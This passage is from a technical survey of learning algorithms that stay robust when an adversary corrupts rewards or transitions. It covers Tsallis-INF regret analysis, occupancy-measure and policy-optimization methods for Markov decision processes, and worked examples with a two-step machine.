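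With a million episodes, C_P = 0 and C_R = 100, the bound is about 11,000, compared with 1,100 for BARBAR-RL against a weak adversary. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the squared term is unavoidable. The lower bound for bandits already implies that it is unavoidable for false rewards.

### The cost of going through every policy

ESTALL saves real episodes but not computation, because it simulates every policy on the list. With 5 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, there are 34 million policies, and simulating even F = 1,000 episodes for each would take about 170 billion table lookups. One backward pass of UCBVI for the same process takes about 250 operations. A sixth state raises the number of policies to about a billion. With ten states and ten steps, there are too many policies even to store an estimated gap for each.

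Chen and colleagues considered replacing ESTALL with efficient exploration methods by Kaufmann et al. and Ménard et al. These methods keep an upper bound on the error of each Q-value and always take the action with the largest bound, until all the bounds are small. Without corruption, they give accurate estimates for all policies without listing the policies one by one.

The replacement faces two obstacles. First, it would have to collect its data using only policies from one group. Chen and colleagues suggest a measure of uncertainty for each policy, but they assume, without providing, an efficient procedure for finding the most uncertain policy in a group. Second, in their analysis, corruption increases the estimation error from ε to √C_P × ε, plus a term of order C_P²ε². ESTALL keeps the first term at ε, so the replacement would make the √T term in the regret bound grow with C_P. They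 left open whether a better measure of uncertainty, or a different algorithm on top, could avoid this.

Wei and colleagues later found an efficient algorithm that does not use ESTALL. It runs versions of UCBVI under different guesses of the corruption level, so it never lists or simulates policies. Its regret is of order min{1/Δ, √T} + C, which also removes the product with C_P. Wei and colleagues left open whether G could replace 1/Δ in this bound.

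## Regularized algorithms for stochastic and adversarial rewards

The bandit algorithms so far take a method designed for random rewards and protect it against false ones. Another approach starts with a method like EXP3, which works for arbitrary rewards but guarantees only √(KT) regret, and improves its regret on random rewards. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) showed in *Tsallis-INF* that a different formula for the probabilities gives regret of order log T / Δ(a) per wrong arm on random rewards and still √(KT) on arbitrary ones. The learner doesn't need to know C or T, or determine which kind of rewards it faces.

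### A penalty made of square roots

EXP3 and Tsallis-INF both follow the regularized leader (FTRL). The leader is the arm with the smallest total estimated loss, and a learner that always played it would be predictable. FTRL instead chooses the probabilities p(a) that minimize

Σ L(a) p(a) + (penalty) / η_t,

where L(a) is the total estimated loss of arm a in earlier rounds. The penalty is smallest when all arms have the same probability, and the learning rate η_t controls its weight. In EXP3 the penalty is Σ p(a) log p(a), which leads to the exponential formula given earlier. Tsallis-INF uses −4 Σ √p(a), a form of Tsallis entropy, with η_t = 2/√t. Setting the derivative to zero gives

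p(a) = 4 / (η_t (L(a) − x))² = t / (L(a) − x)²,

where x is the number, smaller than every L(a), that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An arm that looks bad therefore keeps a much higher probability of being played than under an exponential formula. Suppose that at round 10,000 an arm's estimated loss is 1,000 above the leader's. Tsallis-INF still plays it with probability about 0.008. With the same learning rate, an exponential formula would give a probability of about 2 in a billion, so an arm that looked bad only because of false rewards would have almost no chance to recover.

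The inverse square also works well for random rewards. After t rounds, the total loss of an arm with gap Δ exceeds that of the best arm by about Δt, so the algorithm plays it with probability about t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). Summing over T rounds gives about log T / Δ² plays, the same order as for UCB. Other penalties do not reach this rate as easily. For example, the log-barrier penalty, −Σ log p(a), gives a probability of about 1/(ηΔt), which matches 1/(Δ²t) only if η is proportional to the unknown gap.

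This calculation is only a heuristic, because the estimated losses are noisy. If the learner plays an arm with probability 1/(Δ²t), the standard deviation of the arm's total estimated loss is of order Δt, the same order as the difference in total loss that the learner needs to detect. Earlier algorithms explored more to estimate the gaps reliably, which made their regret grow like log²T or log³T, but the proof for Tsallis-INF does not require gap estimates.

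### One update for three arms

Suppose that at the start of round 36 the total estimated losses of three arms are 20, 27 and 34. With x = 13, the distances L(a) − x are 7, 14 and 21, and the probabilities are 36/49, 36/196 and 36/441, which add up to 1. The learner draws arm 2, which had probability 36/196 ≈ 0.184, and observes a loss of 0.9. Importance weighting adds 0.9 / 0.184 ≈ 4.9 to arm 2's total and nothing to the others.

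| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss before round 36 | 20 | 27 | 34 |
| Probability in round 36 | 0.735 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Estimated loss before round 37 | 20 | 31.9 | 34 |
| Probability in round 37 | 0.808 | 0.106 | 0.086 |

The new probabilities require a new x. Newton's method starts from the old value and repeats the step

x ← x − (Σ p(a) − 1) / (η_t Σ p(a)^(3/2)).

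Here the first step moves x from 13 to 13.245, and the second moves it to 13.233, which is correct to three decimals. Each step takes on the order of K operations, and Zimmert and Seldin report that very few steps are enough. The learner stores only K totals and the last x.

A second version of the estimate reduces the noise by subtracting 1/2 from the loss before dividing by the probability, then adding 1/2 to the estimate of every arm. For a loss of 0.9 and a probability of 0.1, this estimate is 4.5 one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, while the ordinary estimate is 9 or 0. Both estimates average 0.9. The learner applies the second version only to arms whose probability is at least η_t², and doubles the learning rate to 4/√t. These changes reduce the leading term of the regret bound from 4 log T / Δ(a) to log T / Δ(a), which is within a factor of 2 of the best possible when mean rewards are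 close to 1/2. The derivation below uses the ordinary estimate.

### Bounding the regret from above and below

Let p(t, a) be the average probability of choosing arm a in round t. The upper bound on corrupted regret has two parts, as it does for EXP3.

The first part comes from noise. An estimated loss of size z lowers an arm's probability p by about η_t p^(3/2) z, and the resulting regret is at most about half of η_t p^(3/2) z². The average of z² is at most 1/p, so with η_t = 2/√t this regret averages at most about √(p/t).

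The second part comes from the penalty, whose weight 1/η_t = √t/2 grows by about 1/(4√t) per round. Multiplying this increase by 4√p again gives √(p/t). Each arm therefore adds at most about 2√(p/t) per round.

None of this requires any assumptions about the rewards. The sum of √p over K arms is largest when all the probabilities are 1/K, where it equals √K, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T. The corrupted regret is therefore at most about 4√(KT), whatever C is. The exact bound in the theorem is 4√(KT) + 1.

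To use the fact that most rewards are random, the proof first removes the best arm from the sum. Its noise term also contains a factor 1 − p, and √p (1 − p) is at most 1 − p, which is the total probability of the wrong arms. Its penalty term drops out because the regret compares the learner with someone who always plays that arm. Leaving out smaller terms, and summing over rounds and wrong arms only,

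regret ≤ 2 Σ √(p(t, a) / t).

The lower bound is simpler. Without corruption, the regret is exactly the sum of gaps times probabilities, and corruption changes it by at most 2C, so

regret ≥ Σ Δ(a) p(t, a) − 2C.

The upper bound grows with the square root of p and the lower bound with p itself, so wrong arms cannot have high probabilities for long. Zimmert and Seldin call this the self-bounding property. To turn it into a number, take any λ between 0 and 1 and write the regret as (1 + λ) times itself minus λ times itself. Apply the upper bound to the first part and the lower bound to the second. Since 1 + λ is at most 2, this gives

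regret ≤ Σ [4 √(p(t, a) / t) − λ Δ(a) p(t, a)] + 2λC.

The expression in brackets is largest at p = 4 / (λ²Δ(a)²t), where it equals 4 / (λ Δ(a) t). The learner's real probabilities may be different, but they cannot make the expression any larger. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. In this section, let G stand for Σ log T / Δ(a), with the logarithm included. Then

regret ≤ 4G/λ + 2λC.

If C is at most 2G, setting λ = 1 gives 4G + 2C. If C is larger, setting λ = √(2G/C) makes the two terms equal and gives 4√(2GC). Both bounds are of order G + √(GC). The algorithm does not use λ, so its value in the proof can depend on C and the gaps.

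### Ten arms with and without corruption

In the ten-arm example, the sum of 1/Δ(a) is 90. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on corrupted regret for C = 1,000 is about 90 + √(90 × 1,000) = 390. Converting to clean regret can add as much as 2,000. The last two columns below give the theorem's limits for a million rounds, with all constants included.

| C | Order of corrupted regret, no logarithms | Limit on expected corrupted regret | Limit on expected clean regret |
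|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 6,130 | 6,130 |
| 10 | 120 | 6,150 | 6,170 |
| 1,000 | 390 | 8,130 | 10,130 |
| 10,000 | 1,040 | 12,650 | 32,650 |

These bounds are well below the maximum regret of 100,000, whereas the proofs for the race, BARBAR and BARBAT give no useful bound for C = 1,000. In the last row, the bound on corrupted regret is the worst-case bound, 4√(KT) + 1. It becomes the smaller bound at a C of about 3,300, so the square-root term hardly matters in a run of this length. The range of C in which the square-root term gives the best bound widens as T grows.

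### A smaller logarithm

The calculation above allows impossible probabilities. With λ = 1, the worst-case probability of an arm with gap 0.1 is 400/t, so the nine wrong arms together would have a probability above 1 until round 3,600. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) keeps the condition that the probabilities add up to at most 1. This limits the regret in early rounds to order √((K − 1)/t) per round. The sum of 1/t then starts at a later round T₀, so log(T/T₀) replaces log T.

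Let S be the sum of 1/Δ(a) over the wrong arms. For small C, T₀ is of order S²/(K − 1), and the main term falls from S log T to

S log((K − 1)T / S²).

For ten arms, this reduces it from 1,243 to 631. For larger C, the best λ is smaller, which makes the worst probabilities larger and moves T₀ later, roughly in proportion to C. Masoudian and Seldin optimize λ together with the probabilities and obtain a main term of order

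√(C S log((K − 1)T / (CS))).

At C = 1,000 this is about 640, compared with 1,115 for √(GC). As C approaches (K − 1)T/S, which is 100,000 in the example, the logarithm disappears and the bound becomes √((K − 1)T). The same calculation therefore covers everything from random to arbitrary rewards. The improvement over the first analysis is modest, at most a factor of order √(log T / log log T), which is about 2.3 for a million rounds.

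The algorithm itself is the same. The argument also applies to any other learner whose regret is at most Σ √(p(t, a) / t) over wrong arms, up to constants.

### More than one best arm

The derivation assumes that a single arm is best before corruption. If two arms tie for best and the learner plays each half of the time, it incurs no regret, but the proof can remove only one of them from the upper bound. The other adds about 2√(0.5/t) in round t, or about 2,800 over a million rounds. Because its gap is zero, the lower bound has no term to offset this amount.

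Zimmert and Seldin suspected that the assumption of a unique best arm was needed only for their proof. They ran Tsallis-INF 1,000 times on problems with one suboptimal arm and a growing number of equally good best arms, and the extra best arms did not increase the regret. In *Parameter-Free Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms with Hybrid Data-Dependent Regret Bounds*, Ito (2021) then gave a proof for the same algorithm that allows ties for the best arm. The proof uses Ito's "skewed" Bregman divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that allows for a penalty whose weight changes over time.

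Under corruption, allowing ties weakens the bound to G + √(GC) + D + K, where D measures how far the adversary separates the tied arms' rewards. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jin, Liu and Luo, 2023), D is zero for purely random rewards but can be as large as C under corruption. With tied arms, the proven bound can therefore grow linearly with C, even for corrupted regret.

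Jin and colleagues extended the result to other penalties, including the log barrier and the Shannon entropy of EXP3, by giving each arm its own learning rate. For the log barrier, the weight of arm a's penalty is

√((1 + the sum of the arm's past probabilities) / log T).

If the learner plays the arm at the ideal rate, this sum approaches log T / Δ(a)² and the weight approaches 1/Δ(a). The corresponding learning rate is Δ(a), the value that the log barrier needed but the learner could not know in advance.

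Their bounds add a term to S, the number of best arms divided by the smallest positive gap. With five best arms and five arms of gap 0.1, the sum is 50 + 50 = 100, the same as with one best arm and nine arms of gap 0.1. On random rewards, the regret is of order log T times this sum for the log barrier and log²T times it for the Shannon entropy. For the proofs, Jin and colleagues add a small log-barrier term to every penalty to keep the probabilities from changing too fast, but they conjecture that the algorithm works without it.

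### Why √C does not contradict the linear lower bound

Lykouris and colleagues proved that clean regret must grow linearly with C, and that a learner with logarithmic regret on random rewards must also have corrupted regret of order C with constant probability. The first result is consistent with the √(GC) bound for Tsallis-INF, because that bound applies only to corrupted regret. The algorithm's bound for clean regret includes a term linear in C.

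The second result also concerns corrupted regret, so the two theorems differ here in how they treat chance. Suppose arm 1 has a true mean of 0.6 and arm 2 has a true mean of 0.5. For the first 10,000 rounds, the adversary lowers arm 1's apparent mean to 0.4, which takes about 2,000 units of corruption. A learner that plays arm 2 throughout this period earns 1,000 more in corrupted rewards than it would have earned from arm 1. After that, it loses 0.1 per round relative to arm 1 until it detects the change and switches.

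The time of the switch is uncertain because the learner rarely tries arm 1, and a handful of draws can decide when it moves. Suppose that it switches at round 12,000 in half of all runs and at round 28,000 in the other half:

| Round of the switch | Corrupted regret | Clean regret |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | −800 | 1,200 |
| 28,000 | 800 | 2,800 |
| Average | 0 | 2,000 |

Half of the runs end with corrupted regret of order C, as the lower bound requires, but the expected corrupted regret is zero. The upper bound for Tsallis-INF applies only to the average, so it limits the average time of the switch, not the latest time. The clean regret has no negative values to offset the large ones, and its average here equals C.

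Zimmert and Seldin bound the pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the arm that does best on average over all runs. A stricter measure would choose the best arm separately for each run after seeing its rewards. Zimmert and Seldin cite a result by Auer and Chiang that an algorithm with the optimal pseudo-regret on random rewards cannot also have the optimal high-probability bound on adversarial ones, or the optimal expected regret under the stricter measure if the adversary reacts to the learner. A high-probability version of Tsallis-INF would therefore have to give up part of its guarantee. The race and BARBAR have high-probability bounds, but those bounds do not match √(KT) for arbitrary rewards.

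### How low corrupted regret can be

To increase corrupted regret, an adversary has to leave a gap that is too small to detect quickly but large enough that wrong choices add to the regret. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) uses this trade-off to prove a lower bound.

In the ten-arm example with C = 1,000, the adversary can shrink the gap from 0.1 to about 0.032 for 10,000 rounds by changing the mean reward by 0.068 per round, or 684 in total. Detecting a gap of 0.032 among ten arms takes on the order of 10/0.032² = 10,000 rounds, so the learner spends many of them on wrong arms. If it chose at random, it would lose about 285 in reward. The learner would detect a larger gap sooner and would lose less reward per mistake with a smaller one.

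For K arms with a common gap Δ, the general result is that every algorithm has expected corrupted regret of at least order

min{K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), √(KT)}

in some environment. It holds for at least four arms and gaps below 1/4. Ito's lower bound matches the upper bound for Tsallis-INF except for the factor log T inside G. Ito conjectures that the upper bound is the correct one and that a stronger lower bound holds for algorithms that do well on every uncorrupted problem. If the learner sees the rewards of all arms in every round, no such difference remains. The best possible order is then log K / Δ + √(C log K / Δ), up to the worst-case limit of √(T log K), and an exponential formula like that of EXP3, with a learning rate that decreases over time, attains it.

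The theorem covers more than corrupted random rewards. It holds in every environment where the regret is at least the sum of gaps times probabilities minus a constant, because the upper bound requires nothing else. This constant replaces 2C in the derivation above. Ito points out that the analysis excludes a strong adversary, which can make the reward depend on the arm the learner has just drawn. The average loss in a round is then no longer the sum of each arm's loss times its probability, and both sides of the argument fail.

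### Rewards that move together

The broader class includes environments that are heavily corrupted under the usual definition. If the rewards of all arms rise or fall together, C can grow in proportion to T, but the gaps stay the same and the constant in the lower bound is zero, so the regret of Tsallis-INF is still logarithmic.

Zimmert and Seldin tested this over 10 million rounds, with 100 runs per setting. The mean loss alternated between 0 and 1 − Δ for the best arm and between Δ and 1 for all other arms, in phases that were each 1.6 times as long as the one before. UCB had almost linear regret, and so did Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. Tsallis-INF was almost unaffected. On ordinary random rewards, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by Tsallis-INF with the less noisy estimates, while UCB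 and EXP3 had much higher regret.

Zimmert and Seldin left open whether Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret when the adversary may weaken the gaps throughout the run. By round t, the adversary may have changed up to tΔ(a)/4 of the observations of a wrong arm a and up to tΔ_min/4 of those of the best arm, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. These changes can halve a gap on average but never remove it. An earlier algorithm, EXP3++, which adds exploration to EXP3, has regret that is a power of log T in this setting. For Tsallis-INF, the bound above gives only order √T, because the corruption grows in proportion to T. A first version of the paper claimed logarithmic regret here, but Zimmert and Seldin later found that the proof was wrong.

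Later work adapts the regularization to the data in other ways. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (2022) sets the learning rate according to how well the learner has predicted past losses. If an arm's rewards vary little, the learner needs fewer plays to distinguish it from the best arm, so the regret bound is smaller. The bound's leading constant is almost twice that of the lower bound, and the guarantee extends to corrupted rewards.

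## Regularized algorithms in tabular Markov decision processes

FTRL requires the expected loss to be linear in the variables the learner chooses. In a bandit, these are the probabilities of the arms, and the expected loss is linear in them. In a Markov decision process, the expected loss can contain products of probabilities chosen at different steps. Suppose the learner in the two-step machine example repairs the machine at step 1 with probability x and runs it at step 2 with probability y, whatever its condition. The expected reward is 0.2(1 − x) + y(0.2 + 0.6x), which contains the product xy. A change of variables removes such products.

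### Occupancy measures

A policy's occupancy measure gives, for each state s and action a, the probability q(s, a) that an episode visits s and takes a there. Papers in this area usually count the same state at two different steps as two states, so S is the total number of states across all steps. The machine then has three states: worn at step 1, worn at step 2 and sound at step 2.

The table compares two policies. The losses are 1 minus the mean rewards.

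| State and action | Loss | q if the learner repairs, then runs | q if it always runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn at step 1, run | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Worn at step 1, repair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worn at step 2, run | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Worn at step 2, repair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound at step 2, run | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sound at step 2, repair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss of the episode | | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The expected loss is the sum of each q(s, a) times its loss, so it is linear in q. For example, averaging the two columns gives an occupancy measure with an expected loss of 1.4.

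An occupancy measure must also fit the transition probabilities. The values at step 1 must add up to 1, and the total for a sound machine at step 2 must be 3/4 of the value for repairing at step 1. These conditions are linear equations, so FTRL can search over all occupancy measures as it searches over all distributions in a bandit. The learner recovers a policy by dividing q(s, a) by q(s), the total over all actions in that state.

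### One bandit in each state

Zimin and Neu first used this approach for arbitrary rewards, with the Shannon entropy as the penalty. Their regret is of order √(HSAT), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition* (Jin and Luo, 2020) keeps this rate and adds logarithmic regret for random rewards. The transition probabilities must be fixed and known to the learner, so the adversary can corrupt only the rewards.

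Before each episode, the learner finds the q that minimizes the estimated loss plus the penalty and follows the corresponding policy. It then divides each observed loss by q(s, a), which it can calculate exactly because it knows the transition probabilities.

The obvious penalty is the one from Tsallis-INF, −Σ √q(s, a). With it, Jin and Luo could extend the bandit proof only far enough to remove one state-action pair per step from the upper bound on regret. But the best policy for the machine uses two pairs at step 2, because it runs the machine both when it is worn, in a quarter of the episodes, and when it is sound, in the rest. The pair left in the bound would add a term of order √T, as a second optimal arm did in the first proof for Tsallis-INF.

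They therefore used the penalty

−Σ [√q(s, a) + √((q(s) − q(s, a)) / A)],

which treats each state as a bandit whose probabilities add up to q(s) instead of 1. A small log-barrier term keeps q from changing too much between episodes. This penalty lets the proof remove the best action in every state.

The self-bounding calculation for Tsallis-INF then carries over, with q(s, a) in place of p(a) and C_R in place of C. It gives corrupted regret of order U + √(U × C_R), where

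U = HSA log T / gap_min + H²(H³ + A) Σ log T / gap(s, a).

The sum runs over all suboptimal state-action pairs. Every state must have a single optimal action, because a second optimal action would have a gap of zero.

The first term of U has no counterpart in a bandit. It arises because the learner may reach a state more or less often than the best policy does, which changes the penalty. Jin and Luo bound this difference by the total probability of wrong actions, since a learner that took no wrong actions would reach every state exactly as often as the best policy.

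For the machine, the wrong actions have gaps of 0.4, 0.2 and 1, so the inverse gaps add up to 8.5 and U is 400 log T. Over a million episodes, U is about 5,500 and √(HSAT) is about 3,500. Ignoring constants, the gap-dependent bound becomes smaller after about three million episodes.

The worst-case bound holds even if the adversary sets every reward in every episode. SUPERVISED.C gives no guarantee once C reaches √T, but it also works when the transitions are unknown and corrupted. Converting to clean regret adds at most 2C_R, as in a bandit.

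### Shifting the losses

Jin, Huang and Luo (2021), in *The best of both worlds*, showed that the Tsallis-INF penalty with a small log-barrier term is enough after all. Their proof replaces the losses with others that lead FTRL to the same choice but vary less.

Suppose the learner's current policy is to always run the machine. The advantage of an action is the expected loss from taking it once and then returning to the current policy, minus the expected loss from following the current policy. Repairing at step 1 has an advantage of 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. At step 2, repairing a worn machine has an advantage of 0.2 and repairing a sound one has an advantage of 1. Running the machine has an advantage of 0 in every case.

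| Policy | Expected loss | Expected sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 1.6 | 0 |
| Repair, then run | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Always repair | 2 | 0.4 |

Replacing losses with advantages lowers every policy's total by 1.6, so the ranking of the policies and the q that FTRL selects do not change. The algorithm can therefore use the ordinary loss estimates even though the proof is written in terms of advantages.

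The advantage of an action that the learner nearly always takes is close to zero, because taking it is what the current policy does anyway. The best action in each state therefore adds little noise once the learner has settled on it, and the proof can remove it from the bound. With known transitions, this reduces U to

HS log T / gap_min + H⁴ Σ log T / gap(s, a),

or about 2,300 for the machine over a million episodes.

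### Estimating the transitions

The same paper's main result is for transitions that are fixed but unknown. Earlier methods for arbitrary rewards searched over the occupancy measures of every process that fits the data so far. Loss shifting does not work with this approach because calculating advantages requires a single set of transition probabilities.

Jin, Huang and Luo instead divide the run into epochs. A new epoch starts whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled since the current epoch began, so there are at most about SA log T epochs. Within an epoch, FTRL treats the observed transition frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. At the start of the next epoch, it updates the frequencies, discards its loss estimates and restarts.

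This removes the incentive to explore, so the algorithm makes the loss estimates optimistic. For each possible next state s′, the observed frequency p̂(s′ | s, a) has a confidence width of

2√(p̂(s′ | s, a) × Λ / n(s, a)) + 14Λ / (3n(s, a)),

where n(s, a) is the number of visits and Λ is a logarithm. Let B(s, a) be the sum of these widths over the next states, or 1 if the sum is larger. The estimated loss of a pair is then

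(observed loss) / u(s, a) − H × B(s, a),

where the first term is 0 if the learner did not visit the pair. The denominator u(s, a) is the upper occupancy, the largest probability of visiting the pair under any transitions within the confidence widths.

Suppose 80 of 100 repairs at step 1 have succeeded and Λ is 1. The widths are about 0.23 for a sound machine and 0.14 for a worn one. The probability that a repair succeeds could then be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94, and B is 0.36. The algorithm subtracts 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 from the estimated loss of repairing, which encourages the learner to collect more data on repairs.

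Now suppose the learner always repairs the machine first, then runs it, and observes a loss of 0.5 whenever the machine is sound. The upper occupancy is 0.94, so the first term of the estimate is 0.53 in three quarters of the episodes and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.40, which is also below the true loss.

Errors in the estimated transitions normally add regret of order √T, which would rule out a logarithmic bound. Jin, Huang and Luo avoid this by comparing how the errors affect the learner and the best policy. An error at one state-action pair affects the estimated losses of both, and if both visit the pair equally often, the effects cancel. The remaining error depends on how often the learner departs from the best policy, so it is at most a fraction of the regret plus a power of log T.

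The resulting regret is at most of order (H + √A)S√(AT) for arbitrary rewards, ignoring logarithms. For random rewards with corruption, it is of order U + √(U × C_R), where U is now

H³S²(H³ + A) log²T / gap_min + H⁴S(H² + A) Σ log²T / gap(s, a).

One source of the second logarithm is that FTRL restarts in each of the SA log T epochs, and each restart can add regret of order log T.

This bound is on regret measured in corrupted rewards, relative to the best policy for the uncorrupted process. Jin, Huang and Luo guarantee a weaker bound, of order U + C_R, relative to the policy that turns out best under the corrupted rewards. When the transitions are known, their bound is U + √(U × C_R) relative to either policy.

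### Separate updates in each state

Searching over occupancy measures requires solving one optimization problem for the whole process before every episode. Policy optimization instead runs a separate bandit algorithm in each state. *Best of Both Worlds Policy Optimization* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) proved the first logarithmic regret bounds for this approach. The bounds apply to fixed transitions, whether known or unknown.

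The loss of an action in state s is its Q-value under the learner's current policy, the expected loss from taking the action and then following that policy until the end of the episode. The learner estimates this Q-value by dividing the total loss it observed from s onwards by the probability of reaching s and taking the action. If it does not know the transition probabilities, it divides by an upper bound on this probability instead.

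The regret against a comparison policy is the sum of the regrets of these bandit algorithms, each weighted by the probability that the comparison policy reaches that algorithm's state. The regret bound can therefore be large when the learner rarely reaches a state that the comparison policy reaches often. Suppose the learner repairs the machine in only one episode in a hundred. It then finds a sound machine at step 2 with probability 0.0075, and the noise in its estimates for that state is proportional to 1/0.0075. The best policy reaches the state with probability 0.75, so the noise enters the regret bound with a factor of 0.75/0.0075 = 100.

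Dann and colleagues use a bonus that Luo and colleagues introduced in 2021. Let b(s) be the amount that the bandit algorithm in state s may add to its regret in the current episode. The bonus is

B(s, a) = b(s) + (1 + 1/H) × (the largest expected bonus at the next step),

where the maximum is over all plausible transitions. The algorithm subtracts B(s, a) from the estimated loss, so actions that lead to rarely visited states look better. In the regret bound, the learner's own probability of reaching the state then replaces that of the best policy. In the example, the factor falls from 100 to 0.0075/0.0075 = 1. The factor 1 + 1/H compounds over at most H steps, so it raises the bonuses less than threefold.

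Each state also has its own learning rate, which falls faster if the learner rarely visits the state, because the estimates there are noisier. With the Tsallis penalty and known transitions, the regret is of order √(H³SAT) for arbitrary rewards and U + √(U × C_R) for corrupted random ones, with

U = H² Σ log T / gap(s, a).

The worst-case bound is larger than that of the occupancy methods by a factor of H, but U no longer has a separate term for the smallest gap.

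With unknown transitions, the worst-case bound is H²S√(AT), and U becomes H⁴S²A log²T / gap_min. These bounds hold against any fixed policy, including the one best after corruption, which Jin, Huang and Luo had left open. In general, the corruption term includes a second measure that depends on the comparison policy, but for corrupted rewards that measure is also at most of order C_R.

### Bounds that depend on the data

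A worst-case bound of order √T assumes that the losses are as unpredictable as possible. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, replaced T with quantities that can be much smaller. Their paper, published in February, assumes known transitions. With occupancy measures, the regret is of order √(SA × M), ignoring logarithms, where M is the smallest of the following:

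- the total loss L of the best policy, or HT − L;
- the total squared distance of the losses from some fixed set of losses, where each step of an episode counts only its largest deviation;
- the total change in the losses from one episode to the next.

Suppose the machine's rewards have no randomness, and an adversary changes them arbitrarily in 1,000 of a million episodes. Each changed episode has two steps, so the squared distance is at most 2,000. The bound falls to √(6 × 2,000), or about 110, compared with about 3,500 for √(HSAT).

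The algorithm adds a prediction of the next loss to the estimated past losses before it chooses q. The prediction for each state-action pair starts at 1/2 and moves a quarter of the way towards the observed loss at each visit. If the predictions are accurate, the remaining noise is small. Another version uses the average of past losses as the prediction, which gives a smaller U when rewards vary little.

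The paper also gives a policy-optimization algorithm, whose bound for arbitrary rewards is larger by a factor of H. A lower bound of order √(SA × L), and a lower bound of the same form for the squared distance, show that the occupancy method is close to optimal.

In June, Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, extended policy optimization of this kind to fixed but unknown transitions. For random rewards with corruption, their theorem gives a regret of order

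U + √(U × C_R) + H^(3/2) S^(7/2) A^(3/2) log²T, with U = H²S⁴A log²T / gap_min.

Here C_R is the expected total corruption, and the adversary may react to past episodes. The proof requires the best policy for the uncorrupted rewards to be unique.

The main obstacle was the bonus for transition errors, which Dann and colleagues set to H times the relative width of the interval for the probability of reaching a state. These bonuses add up to order √T even if the losses are tiny or perfectly predictable. Li and colleagues multiply the relative width by the error of the loss predictions instead of by H, and add a term proportional to the square of the width. The squares add up to only a power of log T. But the new bonus makes U larger than that of Dann and colleagues by a factor of S²/H², and it is not known whether this increase is necessary.

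Some regret from learning the transitions is unavoidable, so the data-dependent bound has an extra term that measures how much the future loss varies with the next state. Li and colleagues show that without knowing the transitions, every algorithm has regret of at least order H√(SAT) on some process, even if the losses never change. The bound of 110 in the example with 1,000 changed episodes therefore requires knowing how often repairs succeed.

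The next table compares results for fixed transitions. Its last column gives the leading term U, without constants, for the machine over a million episodes.

| Published | Transitions | Method | Order for arbitrary rewards | U for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | known | occupancy measures | √(HSAT) | 5,500 |
| 2021 | known | occupancy measures | √(HSAT) | 2,300 |
| 2023 | known | separate updates | √(H³SAT) | 470 |
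| February 2026 | known | occupancy measures | √(HSAT) or less | 470 |
| February 2026 | known | separate updates | √(H³SAT) or less | 6,500 |
| 2021 | unknown | occupancy measures | (H + √A)S√(AT) | 1,150,000 |
| 2023 | unknown | separate updates | H²S√(AT) | 275,000 |
| June 2026 | unknown | separate updates | H²S√(AT) or less | 618,000 |

When rewards are uncorrupted, the machine's regret cannot exceed 800,000, so the gap-dependent bounds for unknown transitions are of little use for a run of this length, even though the process has only three states. The worst-case bound is of order H²S√(AT), which is about 17,000, or about 234,000 when its logarithm is included. For the June algorithm, U falls below that worst-case bound only after about ten million episodes.

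### Why importance weighting fails under corrupted transitions

All these algorithms divide observed losses by the probability of a visit, or by an upper bound on it. If the adversary changes the transitions in an episode, the true probability can be far above that bound.

Suppose again that the learner repairs the machine in only one episode in a hundred, and that its upper limit on the probability of finding a sound machine at step 2 is about 0.01. In one episode, the adversary ensures that the machine is sound after step 1, whatever the learner does. The learner runs the machine, observes a loss of 0.5 and records an estimate of 0.5/0.01 = 50. Without corruption, it would record such a value in about one episode in a hundred, so the average would be about right, but in the corrupted episode it is certain to record 50.

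Under the best policy, the machine is sound three quarters of the time, so the policy's estimated loss rises by 37.5. But no episode can have a loss above 2, and the adversary has used only 2 units of C_P. This error is larger for states the learner visits less often.

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* by adding another bonus. Their adversary may choose any rewards and transitions but must fix them all before the run starts. They measure corrupted regret and define C_P as the total distance between the transitions and the fixed transition probabilities that fit them best.

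Let c be the transition corruption in one episode and u(s) the upper bound on the probability of visiting state s. The error in the estimated loss of the best policy is at most the sum of c/u(s) over all states, weighted by that policy's probability of reaching each state. If the learner subtracts a bonus of c/u(s) from its loss estimates, its own probability of reaching each state replaces the best policy's in this sum, as in policy optimization. The learner's probability is at most u(s), which cancels the denominator, so each state adds at most c to the regret in one episode and at most C_P over the whole run.

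However, the learner does not know c, even if it knows the total C_P, so Jin, Rouyer and colleagues spread the bonus over the run differently. For each state s, they sort the episodes by u(s) into the ranges 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4 and so on. In each range, the first C_P/(2H) episodes get a bonus of 4H/u(s), and later ones get none.

For the machine with C_P = 100, the bonus is 8/u(s) in the first 25 episodes of each range. The corruption in one episode is at most 2H = 4, so the adversary could fully corrupt only 25 episodes. The bonuses in each range therefore add up to at least as much as the errors, whichever episodes the adversary chose. They add at most 25 × 8 = 200, or 2C_P, to the regret per range, and only about log T ranges matter.

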